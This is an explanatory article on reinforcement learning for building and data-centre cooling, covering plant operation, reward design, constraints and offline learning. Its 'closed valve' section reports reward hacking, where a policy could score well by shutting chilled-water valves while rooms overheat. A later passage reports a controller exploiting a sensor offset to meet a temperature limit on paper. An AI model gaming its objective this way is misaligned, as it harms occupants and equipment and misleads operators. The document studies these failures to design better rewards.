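# Reinforcement learning for building and data-centre cooling, and its safety

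## How a cooling plant works and how a learning controller runs it

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns from a numerical score which action to take in each situation. Researchers have applied it to heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) since about 2003. In HVAC, the actions are choices the building's control system makes throughout the day, such as how many chillers to run, how cold to make the water and how fast to drive the fans. The score is usually the negative of energy use, so using less energy earns a higher score. Space cooling accounts for around 10 per cent of the world's electricity demand (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Data centres in the United States alone consume about 150 terawatt-hours a year (Boldocký, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026,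 *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control*), and nearly all of that ends up as heat.

### From the room to the outside air

Built Environment Plus' *Tech Primer* (2026) describes how the cooling system in a large building moves heat outdoors in several steps. An air handler, essentially a fan and a coil of cold pipes, blows indoor air across the coil, and the heat passes into the chilled water inside. Pumps return the warmed water to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a separate circuit called the condenser-water loop. That loop runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates into a stream of outdoor air and takes the heat with it.

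Operators can adjust every stage of the plant. At the air handler, they can adjust the fan speed, the dampers that mix in fresh air, and the valve that admits water to the coil. In the chilled-water loop, they can adjust the number of chillers running, the temperature of the water leaving them, and the pressure difference that the pumps maintain, which governs how much water reaches the coils. On the condenser side, they can adjust the water flow, the number of towers in use, and the temperature of the water returning from them. Evaporation cannot cool that water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth and is lower in dry air than in humid air. When the wet-bulb temperature is low enough, some plants switch to free cooling and leave the chillers' compressors off.

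Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested a learned controller at two facilities. The table lists what the controller could adjust at one of them. It covers only the water side.

| Part of the plant | Adjustable quantity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Water temperature, one value for each of three chillers | 4–11°C (40–52°F) |
| | Number running | 0–3 |
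| Chilled-water loop | Pressure difference | 86–138 kPa (12.5–20 psi) |
| | Number of pumps | 1–3 |
| Condenser-water loop | Flow | 44–341 litres a second (700–5,400 gallons a minute) |
| | Number of pumps | 1–3 |
| Cooling towers | Water temperature | 4–38°C (40–100°F) |
| | Number in use | 1–3 |
| Free cooling | Number of chillers in this mode | 0–3 |
| | Chilled-water temperature | 6–11°C (42–52°F) |

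A chiller uses less power when it has a smaller temperature difference to overcome, so colder water from the tower saves electricity at the compressor, but the tower fans use more electricity to produce it. The engineering guide *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* recommends a tower setpoint at least 5°F (about 3°C) above the wet-bulb temperature, since fan power becomes excessive below that. The best balance between compressor and fan power depends on the load, the weather, the humidity and the number of machines running.

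### Loops, the building management system and the written rules

Each piece of equipment has a feedback loop of its own. The loop compares a measurement with a setpoint, the target value it has received, and changes the command to a valve, fan or compressor to close the gap. The usual form is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, u is the command, and the three K's are constants that a technician tunes. The proportional term responds to the present gap but cannot remove it entirely. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) simulates a heated room in which a 3°C drop in outdoor temperature leaves a purely proportional loop a third of a degree off its setpoint. The integral term grows while a gap remains, which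 eliminates the offset. The derivative term reacts to the speed of change. Most HVAC technicians leave it out because buildings respond slowly and it makes tuning harder.

The building management system (BMS) coordinates the loops by collecting sensor readings and sending setpoints and start and stop commands to the equipment. In most plants, the setpoints come from a rule-based program called the sequence of operations. The rules can be very simple. At an Australian university, the existing controller holds the chilled water at about 6°C in working hours and about 11°C otherwise, according to *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025).

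The rules for running a plant can be elaborate. The engineering society ASHRAE, whose guidelines much of the industry follows, published a model sequence for chilled-water plants as an addendum to its Guideline 36 (ASHRAE, 2021). In a common layout with chillers in parallel, the plant starts another chiller when the load has exceeded a set share of the running chillers' capacity for 15 minutes and is not already falling fast. It also starts one if the supply water has stayed 2°F (1.1°C) above its setpoint for 15 minutes, whatever the calculated load, because a failed flow meter can make the load look smaller than it is. Each combination of chillers normally has to run for at least 15 minutes. To start a chiller, the plant reduces the load on the running machines, starts a condenser pump, slowly opens a valve, and then turns on the new chiller. A sudden change in load or flow can trip a chiller,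 meaning that its own protection shuts it down.

A learned controller can fit into this structure in several places. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish controllers that tune the constants of a PID loop, controllers that replace the loop, hybrids that combine learning with a planning method, and supervisory controllers that write setpoints and schedules. Luo and colleagues built a supervisory controller that took over the decisions previously made by the sequence of operations and left the lower-level loops unchanged.

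### What fixed rules leave unclaimed

A sequence of operations must first keep the building cool, and many do little more. *Feature Engineering Approach to Building Load Prediction* (2025) points out that conventional chiller sequencing follows the temperature and flow of the supply water, so it meets the load regardless of how efficiently each machine is running. Writing better rules is hard because there are so many possible combinations of settings. Luo and colleagues estimate about 10 million, even with only four values for each continuous quantity. The best combination changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment, so engineers settle for coarse rules. In the data that Luo and colleagues compared, the existing controller kept the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the learned controller mostly chose lower values and total plant power was lower. This comparison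 rests on a few data points picked for their similar conditions.

The loss is easy to calculate for the plant that Boldocký and colleagues simulated. Each of its identical chillers can remove 500 kW of heat and is most efficient at roughly half load. The rule-based controller starts another chiller when the running ones exceed 60 per cent of their capacity and stops one when they fall below 15 per cent. This wide gap prevents rapid switching, but it also means that once two chillers are on, the load has to fall below 150 kW before one stops. At 200 kW, both are still running. By the paper's efficiency curve, they draw about 68 kW of electricity together, while a single chiller would draw about 44 kW.

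A neural-network policy used up to 11 per cent less energy than this rule over a simulated week, but it matched the load less closely, with a mean error of 9.3 per cent against the rule's 5.9. The rule was also a weak baseline. ASHRAE's sequence stops a chiller with a screw or scroll compressor once the remaining machines could carry the load at under 80 per cent of capacity. In the simulated plant, that threshold would be 400 kW, close to the point, just under 390 kW, where one chiller starts to use less energy than two. Much of what a learned controller can save therefore depends on how carefully the rules it replaces were written.

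### Planning with a model, or learning a policy

Model predictive control (MPC) was the main alternative to fixed rules before reinforcement learning arrived. An MPC controller plans its actions over a forecast period, carries out the first, then takes new measurements and forecasts and plans again (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*). It needs a model that predicts how the plant will respond, which someone has to build and maintain for every building. MPC can also require a lot of computing. Each chiller can be on or off, so the number of possible schedules multiplies with every chiller and every step of the plan. In Boldocký and colleagues' tests with two and three chillers, the MPC solver mostly reached its 180-second limit, which was also the time between decisions. Their trained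 network produced an answer in about 0.2 milliseconds.

Reinforcement learning does most of that work beforehand. It produces a policy, a rule that maps sensor readings to actions, from a building's records, a simulation or experience in the live plant. Khabbazi and colleagues call it "potentially model-free". The qualifier is needed because a policy trained in simulation depends on a model, as MPC does, but uses it during training rather than during operation. Boldocký and colleagues trained a network by following gradients through explicit equations of the plant, a method that is not exactly reinforcement learning or MPC.

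MPC has been tested in real buildings more often than reinforcement learning has. Khabbazi and colleagues found 90 papers with field tests of MPC and 16 with field tests of reinforcement learning. They also found 638 papers on reinforcement learning that used only simulations or laboratory tests.

### Cooling as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward and a discount factor. Each of these has a concrete meaning in Luo and colleagues' plant.

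The state s is an array of sensor readings at one moment, including temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. The team chose 50 of the 176 available readings. The action a is a set of twelve values, one for each setpoint and equipment count in the table above. Each time step lasts five minutes, so a day yields only about 300 examples. The transition function describes how a state and an action lead to the next state. In practice, the plant, the weather, the occupants and the BMS together determine it, and nobody has written it down. The reward r is the negative of the energy the plant used during the five minutes.

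The aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

G = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future energy use gets. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a kilowatt-hour used an hour from now counts 89 per cent as much as one used now, and a kilowatt-hour used a day from now counts about 6 per cent as much. Luo and colleagues didn't discount and instead ended the sum after a fixed period, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

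A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. For a cooling plant, the return is the negative of energy use, so the setpoints with the largest Q are those with the lowest expected consumption, counting both the energy used now and the energy used later under π. If Q were known exactly, choosing the action with the largest value in every state would give a policy at least as good as π. Most of the learning effort therefore goes into estimating Q from limited data.

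The Markov description fits a building only approximately, because it assumes that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and a building's sensors do not capture that much. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point to the heat stored in the walls and pipework, which sensors measure only partly, and to weather and occupancy, which change independently of the cooling system. The usual remedy is to add earlier readings, the time and date, and forecasts to the state.

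### One chiller or two

Choosing how many chillers to run is a good test of a learning controller, because the best number changes with the load. Luo and colleagues plotted chiller power against load for hours when the wet-bulb temperature was between 55 and 60°F (13 to 16°C). Two chillers used more power than one at around 200 tons of cooling (one ton is about 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons.

Whether one chiller or two uses less power depends on the load. Every running chiller has some base consumption, which makes a second machine wasteful when the load is light. Near full load, a single chiller becomes inefficient, and sharing the work saves more power than the second machine's base consumption adds. The equations of Boldocký and colleagues reproduce this pattern on a smaller scale: at a load of 450 kW, one chiller draws about 137 kW, while two together draw about 95 kW.

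A lookup table does not solve the problem because chillers cannot be switched freely. Frequent starts and stops wear them out, and at Luo and colleagues' site a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose one of Boldocký and colleagues' chillers is running at a load of 450 kW, which will fall to 200 kW in half an hour and stay there. Two chillers would clearly use less power for the next five minutes, but the second would have to stay on for two hours. Over that time the pair would use about 150 kWh, compared with about 135 kWh for the single chiller. A controller can identify the better choice only by taking later consumption into account.

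Switching a chiller off carries a different risk. The controller must first predict whether the remaining machines can meet the load for the next two hours. If it wrongly predicts that they can, the water gets too warm, which is more serious than a higher bill. Boldocký and colleagues simulated a steep rise in load on a plant whose chillers could increase their output only gradually. The fixed rule started an extra chiller too late, and the returning water exceeded its temperature limit. The network avoided this by starting chillers in advance, but it had a considerable advantage because it was given the exact future load.

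In the live trials by Luo and colleagues, hand-written rules based on engineering knowledge and the plant's past data set the number of chillers. The learned model chose the remaining settings based on only the next 15 minutes. That was long enough for something like a flow setpoint, which takes effect within about five minutes. The order in which the chillers take turns plays out over weeks, and the team left that decision out of the experiment. They therefore did not use reinforcement learning for the plant's most clearly sequential decisions.

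### Where safety enters

The reward described above includes only energy use, but a cooling plant protects things worth far more than its electricity, such as the servers in a data centre. In November 2025, a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, went down for about ten hours, which halted the markets of the exchange operator CME Group. Staff had put the cooling towers into a cold-weather mode without following the protocol, and the first attempts at repair made matters worse, according to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025). CyrusOne's own statement, in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), refers to mistakes in draining the towers before a frost. No learned controller was involved, and industry executives blamed the site's lack of automatic controls that could have overridden the error. But learned controllers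 also adjust cooling towers, so the case gives an idea of the damage a wrong command to them can do.

Automatic control has failed too. In August 2019 a bug in third-party cooling software disabled the control system at an Amazon Web Services site in Tokyo. The cooling should have defaulted to maximum, but in one building it shut down, The Stack reports, and an emergency mode for expelling hot air also failed. Learned controllers usually depend on a fallback of this kind, so the fallback's reliability matters as much as the controller's.

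In offices and schools the concern is the people inside, who need fresh air to dilute the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Cooling that air on a hot day takes energy, so a reward for saving energy favours bringing in less of it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller for an air handler whose reward covered only temperature. A separate rule overrode any action that would have raised carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. Conventional rules do not guarantee such a limit either. In another building the paper discusses, stepped ventilation rules briefly let the level reach 1,046 parts per million.

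Poor control can also damage the plant. Chillers need a minimum flow of water, and most need a minimum difference between the temperatures of the condenser water and the chilled water. *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* therefore advises against tower water below 65°F (18°C) for chillers made before 1999 and below 55°F (13°C) for newer ones. Rewarding a controller for saving energy pushes it towards these limits, because colder tower water reduces the compressor's energy use.

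## What the controller is told to achieve: rewards, penalties and limits

A designer can steer a learned controller away from overheating rooms and damaging chillers by penalising these outcomes or by forbidding them. The first method adds a penalty to the reward, so the controller loses points for a warm room as well as for using electricity. The second minimises only energy use, within limits that the controller has to respect. In one simulated house, the choice of method changed energy use by up to a third.

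### A price or a limit

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, write out both versions for a building whose temperature should stay within a comfort band. Let ℓ be the energy used in one time step and c the number of degrees by which the room is outside the band. The weighted version is:

minimise E[Σ (ℓ + w·c)]

The constrained version is:

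minimise E[Σ ℓ], subject to c = 0 at every step

E is the average over everything the controller cannot know in advance, such as the weather. The weight w sets how many units of energy count as equal to one unit of discomfort. The reward is −(ℓ + w·c).

The weighted problem always has a solution, but that solution doesn't guarantee that the temperature stays within any limits, because the controller allows discomfort whenever avoiding it costs more than w. Solving the constrained problem guarantees that the room stays inside the band, provided that some sequence of actions can keep it there. If a chiller is out of order on a hot afternoon, there may be no such sequence, and the designer has to decide separately what the controller does then. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the controller predicts the building's response.

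Suppose that running a chiller for an hour uses 100 kWh and prevents 2 degree-hours of overheating, where a degree-hour is one degree too warm for one hour. If the controller is penalised one point per kWh and w points per degree-hour, the penalty is 100 points for running the chiller and 2w for leaving it off. When w is below 50, leaving it off gives the smaller penalty, and a good learning algorithm will learn to do so. Setting w to 60 keeps the chiller on under these conditions. But if hotter weather raises the energy needed to prevent the same 2 degree-hours to 150 kWh, the threshold rises to 75, and the controller stops cooling when people need it most.

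The penalty is also the same whether a room is one degree too warm for two hours or eight degrees too warm for fifteen minutes, because both add up to 2 degree-hours. The larger excess could be far worse for a room full of servers.

### What the weight did in a simulated house

Liebeskind and colleagues tried both versions on a standard simulation of a 192-square-metre house in Brussels, which a heat pump warms through the floor. They tested MPC and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), each with twelve different weights. A weight of 1 in their units equals 4 kWh per degree-hour for the whole house.

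At the lowest weights on discomfort, the best policy was never to heat. The house then accumulated 2,390 degree-hours of discomfort in two weeks, an average of about 7°C outside the band. MPC began to heat once the weight reached roughly 0.3 to 0.4 kWh per degree-hour, and the learned controllers began at somewhat lower weights. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 cut the learned controllers' discomfort to about a seventh and increased their energy use by 5 to 9 per cent.

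The table compares the largest of the twelve weights with the hard limit. The figures are averages over three two-week tests outside summer.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
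| DDPG, hard limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |

None of the controllers with a hard limit stayed within it. Zero discomfort was impossible because the simulation could start with the house already outside the band, and the house has no cooling. The learning algorithms enforce a limit through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training raises when the predicted violation exceeds an allowance and lowers when the violation is smaller. The allowance was zero, so the multiplier could only rise. In every run it reached the ceiling of 100 that the researchers had set, at which one degree-hour of discomfort counted as much as about 400 kWh of energy.

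The hard limit therefore acted like a very high penalty weight. Moving from a weight of 2 to the hard limit took about 13 kWh of extra energy for each further degree-hour avoided with MPC, and 25 to 75 kWh with the learned controllers. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding a degree-hour took less than 1 kWh.

These results cover one house in one climate, with perfect weather forecasts. Still, at a weight of 2, the three methods' energy use differed by at most 2 per cent, while switching to a hard limit raised it by 7 to 33 per cent. Field comparisons of MPC and reinforcement learning usually test each method with a single formulation, so part of any reported difference may come from how the researchers stated the goal.

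### Where weights come from

Researchers mostly choose the weights in a reward by trial and error. A review by Togashi, cited by Liebeskind and colleagues, covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark that spans thousands of simulated buildings, warns that results are highly sensitive to the weights and that each building needs its own. It therefore rescales energy and discomfort to a similar size in every building, so that one weight can express the same trade-off in all of them.

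Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, explain their choice of comfort penalty more openly than most. They ran a learned controller for nine days in a test office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with heated mannequins at the desks. The cooling system used at most about 0.25 kWh in a 15-minute step, and the team wanted comfort to outweigh energy tenfold, so they set the penalty at 2.5 for each degree outside the comfort band. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the room still overheated on a hot day, when the controller kept the chilled water too warm. The researchers suspect that the training was at fault rather than the penalty weight.

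Mild weather can hide a badly chosen weight in the reward. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, used Google's simulation of a California office, where the reward gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.4 each. On the July day they simulated, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20°C, a policy that always chose the lowest heating settings kept every occupied room comfortable and cost less than any learned policy in the same range of settings. Cutting the comfort weight to 0.05 made almost no difference. Minimal heating was the right choice that day, so the test could not show whether either weight would keep occupants comfortable in January.

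The discount factor is also part of the goal. Li and Zhang found that the simulator multiplied the algorithm's factor of 0.99 by a second one of 0.9, giving 0.891 for each five-minute step. At that rate, a penalty three hours ahead counts for less than 2 per cent of its value, compared with about 70 per cent at 0.99. Because the comfort term is also zero while the building is empty, a controller trained this way gains almost nothing by warming the rooms well before people arrive. When the researchers restored the longer horizon and doubled the comfort weight, the controller heated in advance and the daily cost rose by 3.6 per cent.

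### The closed valve

The chiller example has a real counterpart in a system for hotels, which so far has only run in shadow mode, with its advice recorded and not carried out. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, trained a policy to set the valves that admit chilled water to air handlers and room units. The energy part of the reward compares consumption E with a target T:

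- when E is at or above T, the controller loses α·(E − T);
- when E is below T, it gains β·(T − E).

If the controller receives a bonus for using less energy than the target, it can earn the largest bonus at every step by keeping the valve closed while the room gets hotter. The team therefore set β to zero.

The comfort part of the reward made the problem worse. It is zero within half a degree of the setpoint and falls to a minimum of −1 at two degrees. With weights of 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy, the worst discomfort lowers the reward by only 0.4 points a step. Ignoring two smaller terms for moving and opening the valve, keeping the valve closed would therefore have earned a higher reward than keeping the room comfortable at the target consumption whenever β·T exceeded two-thirds.

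Setting β to zero removes the bonus, but the cap on the discomfort penalty remains. If keeping the room comfortable takes enough energy above the target, closing the valve can still score better. The cap also gives the algorithm less guidance, since a room five degrees too warm scores no worse than one two degrees too warm. In one simulated training run, the penalty was at its cap for between 11 and 51 per cent of the policy's steps. For the fan-coil units that serve individual rooms, the team dropped the energy term.

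*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way, and the closed valve fits that definition. The policy would have maximised the reward as it was written. The remedy was to change the reward, because a better algorithm would only have found the closed valve sooner.

### Eighty-three limits

In their trials with Trane, Luo and colleagues instead had the controller minimise energy use alone, subject to 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. An action constraint limits a command, for example a chiller setpoint of at most 42°F (5.6°C), so the controller can guarantee compliance by checking the command before sending it. An observation constraint limits what happens afterwards, for example that a water temperature stays at or below 45°F (7.2°C) throughout the coming period, and the controller can only predict whether it will be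 met.

Facility managers found it easy to look at a situation and say whether it broke a rule. Listing every rule in advance, as inequalities, was much harder, and they had never had to do it before. Some of the rules were intricate. One temperature t₁ had to satisfy:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)·(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

The six quantities on the right were a mixture of live measurements and values chosen by the manager, and they could change over time.

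Rules that are each reasonable can also combine to leave the controller with no permitted action. For example, a plant with one chiller running might have three rules: no more condenser pumps than chillers, two pumps for any flow above 170 litres a second, and a minimum flow of 180. No command satisfies all three. Luo and colleagues ran into conflicts of this kind when their controller had no permitted action left to choose. They traced the cause and worked with Trane to resolve it. They found other excessive limits by comparing the learned controller with the existing one, which sometimes took actions that the learned controller would have chosen but was not allowed to. The existing controller also broke some of the new observation limits.

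A limit of this kind applies to a sensor's reading, which may differ from the actual temperature. At one site, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe. The limit of 45°F applied to the master sensor, so the controller learned that it could set a chiller to 47°F. This saved energy without breaking the limit. If the master sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have delivered water that was too warm without a recorded violation.

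### Limits that are easy to leave out

The rules most likely to be missing are those the old equipment followed without anyone having to think about them, such as supplying fresh air. The live reward in Guo and colleagues' test office covered only energy and temperature. The list of available actions ensured ventilation by keeping the outdoor-air damper at least 20 per cent open during occupied hours. On mild days the controller opened the damper fully for free cooling, which also lowered the carbon dioxide level. On hot days only the 20 per cent minimum ensured fresh air, because nothing in the reward favoured ventilation.

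Humidity was missing from that reward as well. Chilled water dries air while cooling it, because moisture condenses on the cold coil, and warmer water removes less. The controller could save chiller energy by raising the water temperature from 6.7 to 10°C, with no penalty if the room became damp. Guo and colleagues added a penalty above 60 per cent relative humidity only in their later simulations. Mould needs days or weeks of damp to grow, but Luo and colleagues' model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Such short predictions would not show the need for a humidity limit, so a controller has to be given one.

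Water temperature can also affect health. Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in warm water, roughly between 25 and 45°C, and cooling towers can spread it in fine droplets. The tower setpoint in Luo and colleagues' trial could be as high as 38°C. Operators rely mainly on chemical treatment and cleaning to keep towers safe, but a controller that decides how many towers to use can leave water standing in an idle one. Hot-water systems have a more direct conflict between health and energy saving, because common guidance is to store the water at 60°C or above, but a heat pump uses less electricity if the tank is cooler.

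A comfort reward is most likely to conflict with the limit on equipment wear. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a smaller temperature swing requires an on/off heater or chiller to switch more often, and that excessive cycling makes burners fail early. Some designers therefore penalise control changes. The reward in *ADAPT* (2026) includes a smoothness penalty, and the hotel system penalises each valve movement. Neither penalty counts compressor starts, which a small setpoint change can trigger. Luo and colleagues limit starts directly, with a rule against cycling a chiller more than once every two hours.

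### Stand-ins for comfort

No sensor measures comfort, so the reward has to use a substitute. The simplest is a temperature band, which requires only a thermometer. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) applies no penalty between 20 and 26°C, and outside that band applies a penalty proportional to the distance from it. But since every temperature in the band scores the same, the energy term favours staying close to 26°C all summer.

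An adaptive band moves with the weather, because people get used to warmth. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give its centre as 0.31 times the running average of the outdoor temperature, plus 17.8. The centre is therefore 20.9°C when that average is 10°C, and about 25.6°C when it is 25°C.

The more elaborate option is the predicted mean vote (PMV), part of the international standard ISO 7730. It estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), based on air temperature, radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. A second formula converts it to the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

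PPD = 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

The predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD) is 5 per cent even in a perfect room, where the predicted mean vote (PMV) is 0, and rises to 26 per cent at a PMV of 1. *ADAPT* bases a reward on the mean PPD, which can look acceptable even when one room is bad. Four rooms at 5 per cent and one at 30 per cent have the same mean as five tolerable rooms at 10 per cent each.

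Most buildings cannot measure all six PMV inputs. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, built a PMV reward for five simulated homes by assuming the air speed, the activity level and one set of clothing per season. Their simulator did not provide the indoor temperature, so they used the outdoor temperature instead. The controller cannot affect the outdoor temperature, so the resulting comfort score gives it very little information about the effect of its own actions. The trained policy cost 15 per cent more to run than the simulator's fixed rules, while a policy trained with a plain penalty for missing the setpoint cost 11 per cent more. The experiment shows that using a respected formula can make a reward look better founded than it is, but it is weak evidence about PMV itself.

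*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) calculates discomfort from occupants' own feedback instead of the formula, giving recent responses the most weight. This comes closest to measuring what people feel, but it misses those who put up with a cold office and don't report it.

### When a penalty is good enough

The best argument for soft penalties is that many limits can be slightly exceeded without serious harm. Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations of their observation constraints, and a temperature half a degree too high for ten minutes does not justify shutting down a controller. A penalty also lets the learning algorithm rank two bad options, which a list of forbidden states does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) uses a weighted reward designed to put comfort first whenever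 a room is outside its limits.

Luo and colleagues tried to work out how large a penalty each violation deserved, but found it very hard to get specific values. They also decided against training a neural network to choose actions directly, partly because they would have had to balance dozens of such values.

*Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, adds the mathematical objection that sometimes no weight gives the right answer. Suppose a plant can run no chillers, one or two for an afternoon, using 0, 60 or 100 kWh and leaving 10, 5 or 0 degree-hours of overheating. If the manager allows 5 degree-hours, one chiller is the acceptable choice that uses the least energy. But the weighted sum is lowest with no chillers when the weight on overheating is below 10, and with two when it is above 10, so no weight selects one chiller. In the Brussels house, energy use rose fairly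 steadily with the weight, probably because the heat pump could adjust its output continuously. Plants that switch large machines on and off are more prone to the problem.

A penalty also implies that enough saved energy can make up for a violation. That is reasonable for a slightly warm lobby. *ADAPT* uses a weighted sum of energy and temperature violations for a data centre, although it describes the temperature limits as critical to the reliability of the equipment. A violation in simulation only lowers the score, but in a working data centre the same reward would favour overheating the servers if that saved enough electricity.

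## Learning from a building's own records

A controller needs examples of what its actions do. Trial and error on a running plant is slow and can be dangerous, and few buildings have an accurate simulation. But most large buildings keep months or years of sensor readings and commands in the BMS. Offline (or batch) reinforcement learning produces a policy from such records alone. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the cost, risk and delay of collecting data in real time. Records from a building that follows fixed rules are hard to learn from, because they mostly show the same few actions in the same conditions.

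### From a log to a policy

A building's records need cleaning before a controller can learn from them. At their first site, Luo and colleagues found missing data, sensors stuck at one value, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints.

Software then cuts the log into transitions, each with a state s, the action a that the existing controller took, the reward r, and the next state s′. Engineers can calculate the reward afterwards from the recorded energy use and temperatures, so the log may predate any plan to use reinforcement learning. A year of records at five-minute intervals yields about 105,000 transitions.

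The algorithm next estimates the action-value function Q. The simpler way is to add up the rewards that actually followed each recorded action, which is known as a Monte Carlo estimate. Luo and colleagues did this with the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The alternative, temporal-difference learning, uses only the first reward from the log and takes the rest from the current estimate of Q:

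target for Q(s, a) = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Temporal-difference learning can combine a morning that went well on one day with an afternoon that went well on another, which plain sums cannot. But the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, including ones the existing controller never took.

### Two water temperatures

Suppose a plant can supply water at 6°C or 10°C, and the existing controller always chose 6°C. Conditions never change, the plant uses 100 kWh an hour at 6°C, and the discount factor is 0.9 per hour. The true value of staying at 6°C is then −100/(1 − 0.9) = −1,000. At 10°C the fans would work much harder, so the plant would use 130 kWh an hour. The true value of choosing 10°C for one hour and then returning to 6°C is −130 + 0.9·(−1,000) = −1,030.

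The log contains no evidence of this, but a neural network still outputs a value for 10°C. Suppose that value is always 20 higher than the value for 6°C. The first update sets the value of 6°C to −100 + 0.9·(−980) = −982, so the value of 10°C rises to −962.

| | Estimate for 6°C | Estimate for 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1,000 | −980 |
| After 1 update | −982 | −962 |
| After 2 updates | −966 | −946 |
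| After 10 updates | −883 | −863 |
| Eventually | −820 | −800 |
| True value | −1,000 | −1,030 |

An error of 20 on an action that nobody took has become an error of 180 on an action that appears thousands of times in the log. In general, an error of δ grows to γδ/(1 − γ), so with a discount factor of 0.99 the error would have reached 1,980. The resulting policy chooses 10°C and uses 30 per cent more energy. A controller learning in the live plant would try 10°C, measure 130 kWh and correct its estimate, but a controller trained offline can't test the action during training.

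If the network's estimate for 10°C had been too low, taking the maximum would have excluded it, and the error would have had no effect. Errors therefore push values up instead of cancelling out. With thousands of possible actions, some estimates will be too high, and the maximum selects those. The Monte Carlo method avoids this build-up of errors during training, but a controller that later picks the best of many candidate actions can still pick one because its estimate is too high.

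### Records in which cooling seems to do nothing

Even a perfect algorithm would struggle to learn the effect of cooling from many building logs. Suppose a controller holds a room at exactly 24°C by opening the chilled-water valve 20 per cent on a mild day and 80 per cent on a hot one. The logged temperature never changes, so a model can predict it perfectly while ignoring the valve. If a less capable controller lets the room get slightly warmer on hot days, its log shows the valve open wider when the room is warmer, and a simple statistical fit would imply that cooling warms the room. This is an example of confounding, because the heat outside affects both the valve and the room, and the fit attributes its effect to the valve. Adding the weather to the model helps, but sensors only partly capture sunshine, open windows and the number of people in the room.

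Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, measured the problem in simulated buildings, where a day can be rerun with only the thermostat setting changed. A simplified physical model, fitted to ordinary operating data, forecast temperatures in a Chicago heating season better than any other method tested, but its error in predicting the effect of a changed setting was 1.36°C, compared with 0.75°C for Wang's method. In Phoenix, the same kind of model got the direction of cooling's effect wrong in 99 per cent of time steps.

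The model that forecast best in one city got the sign of cooling's effect wrong in the other, Phoenix, where it forecast worst. The paper's summary combines these results when it says that the model with the best forecasts got the sign wrong. In Phoenix, the model's error on the effect of cooling was 0.64°C, the same as that of a forecaster that ignores the controls, so the wrong-way effect it predicted was probably close to zero. That is still a problem for a controller, which would have no basis for choosing between settings.

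### The energy model that ignored the controls

Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from a real plant's existing controller, and many of its settings never changed in that time. Their early models predicted energy use well from the weather, load and other sensor readings, but the predictions did not change when the team altered the settings. Mean squared prediction error, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal the fault because the settings hardly varied in the test data either.

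The team therefore wrote tests of the model's sensitivity. A test takes one recorded moment, changes a single action, keeps every other input fixed, and compares the predicted change with an expected one. For instance, it moves a chiller's setpoint from 42°F (5.6°C) up or down by half a degree Fahrenheit and checks the change in energy use. Another test switches from two chillers to one at low load. The expected changes, a few dozen relationships in all, came from engineers' knowledge and from comparing recorded hours with similar loads and weather. The overall score averages the size of the errors:

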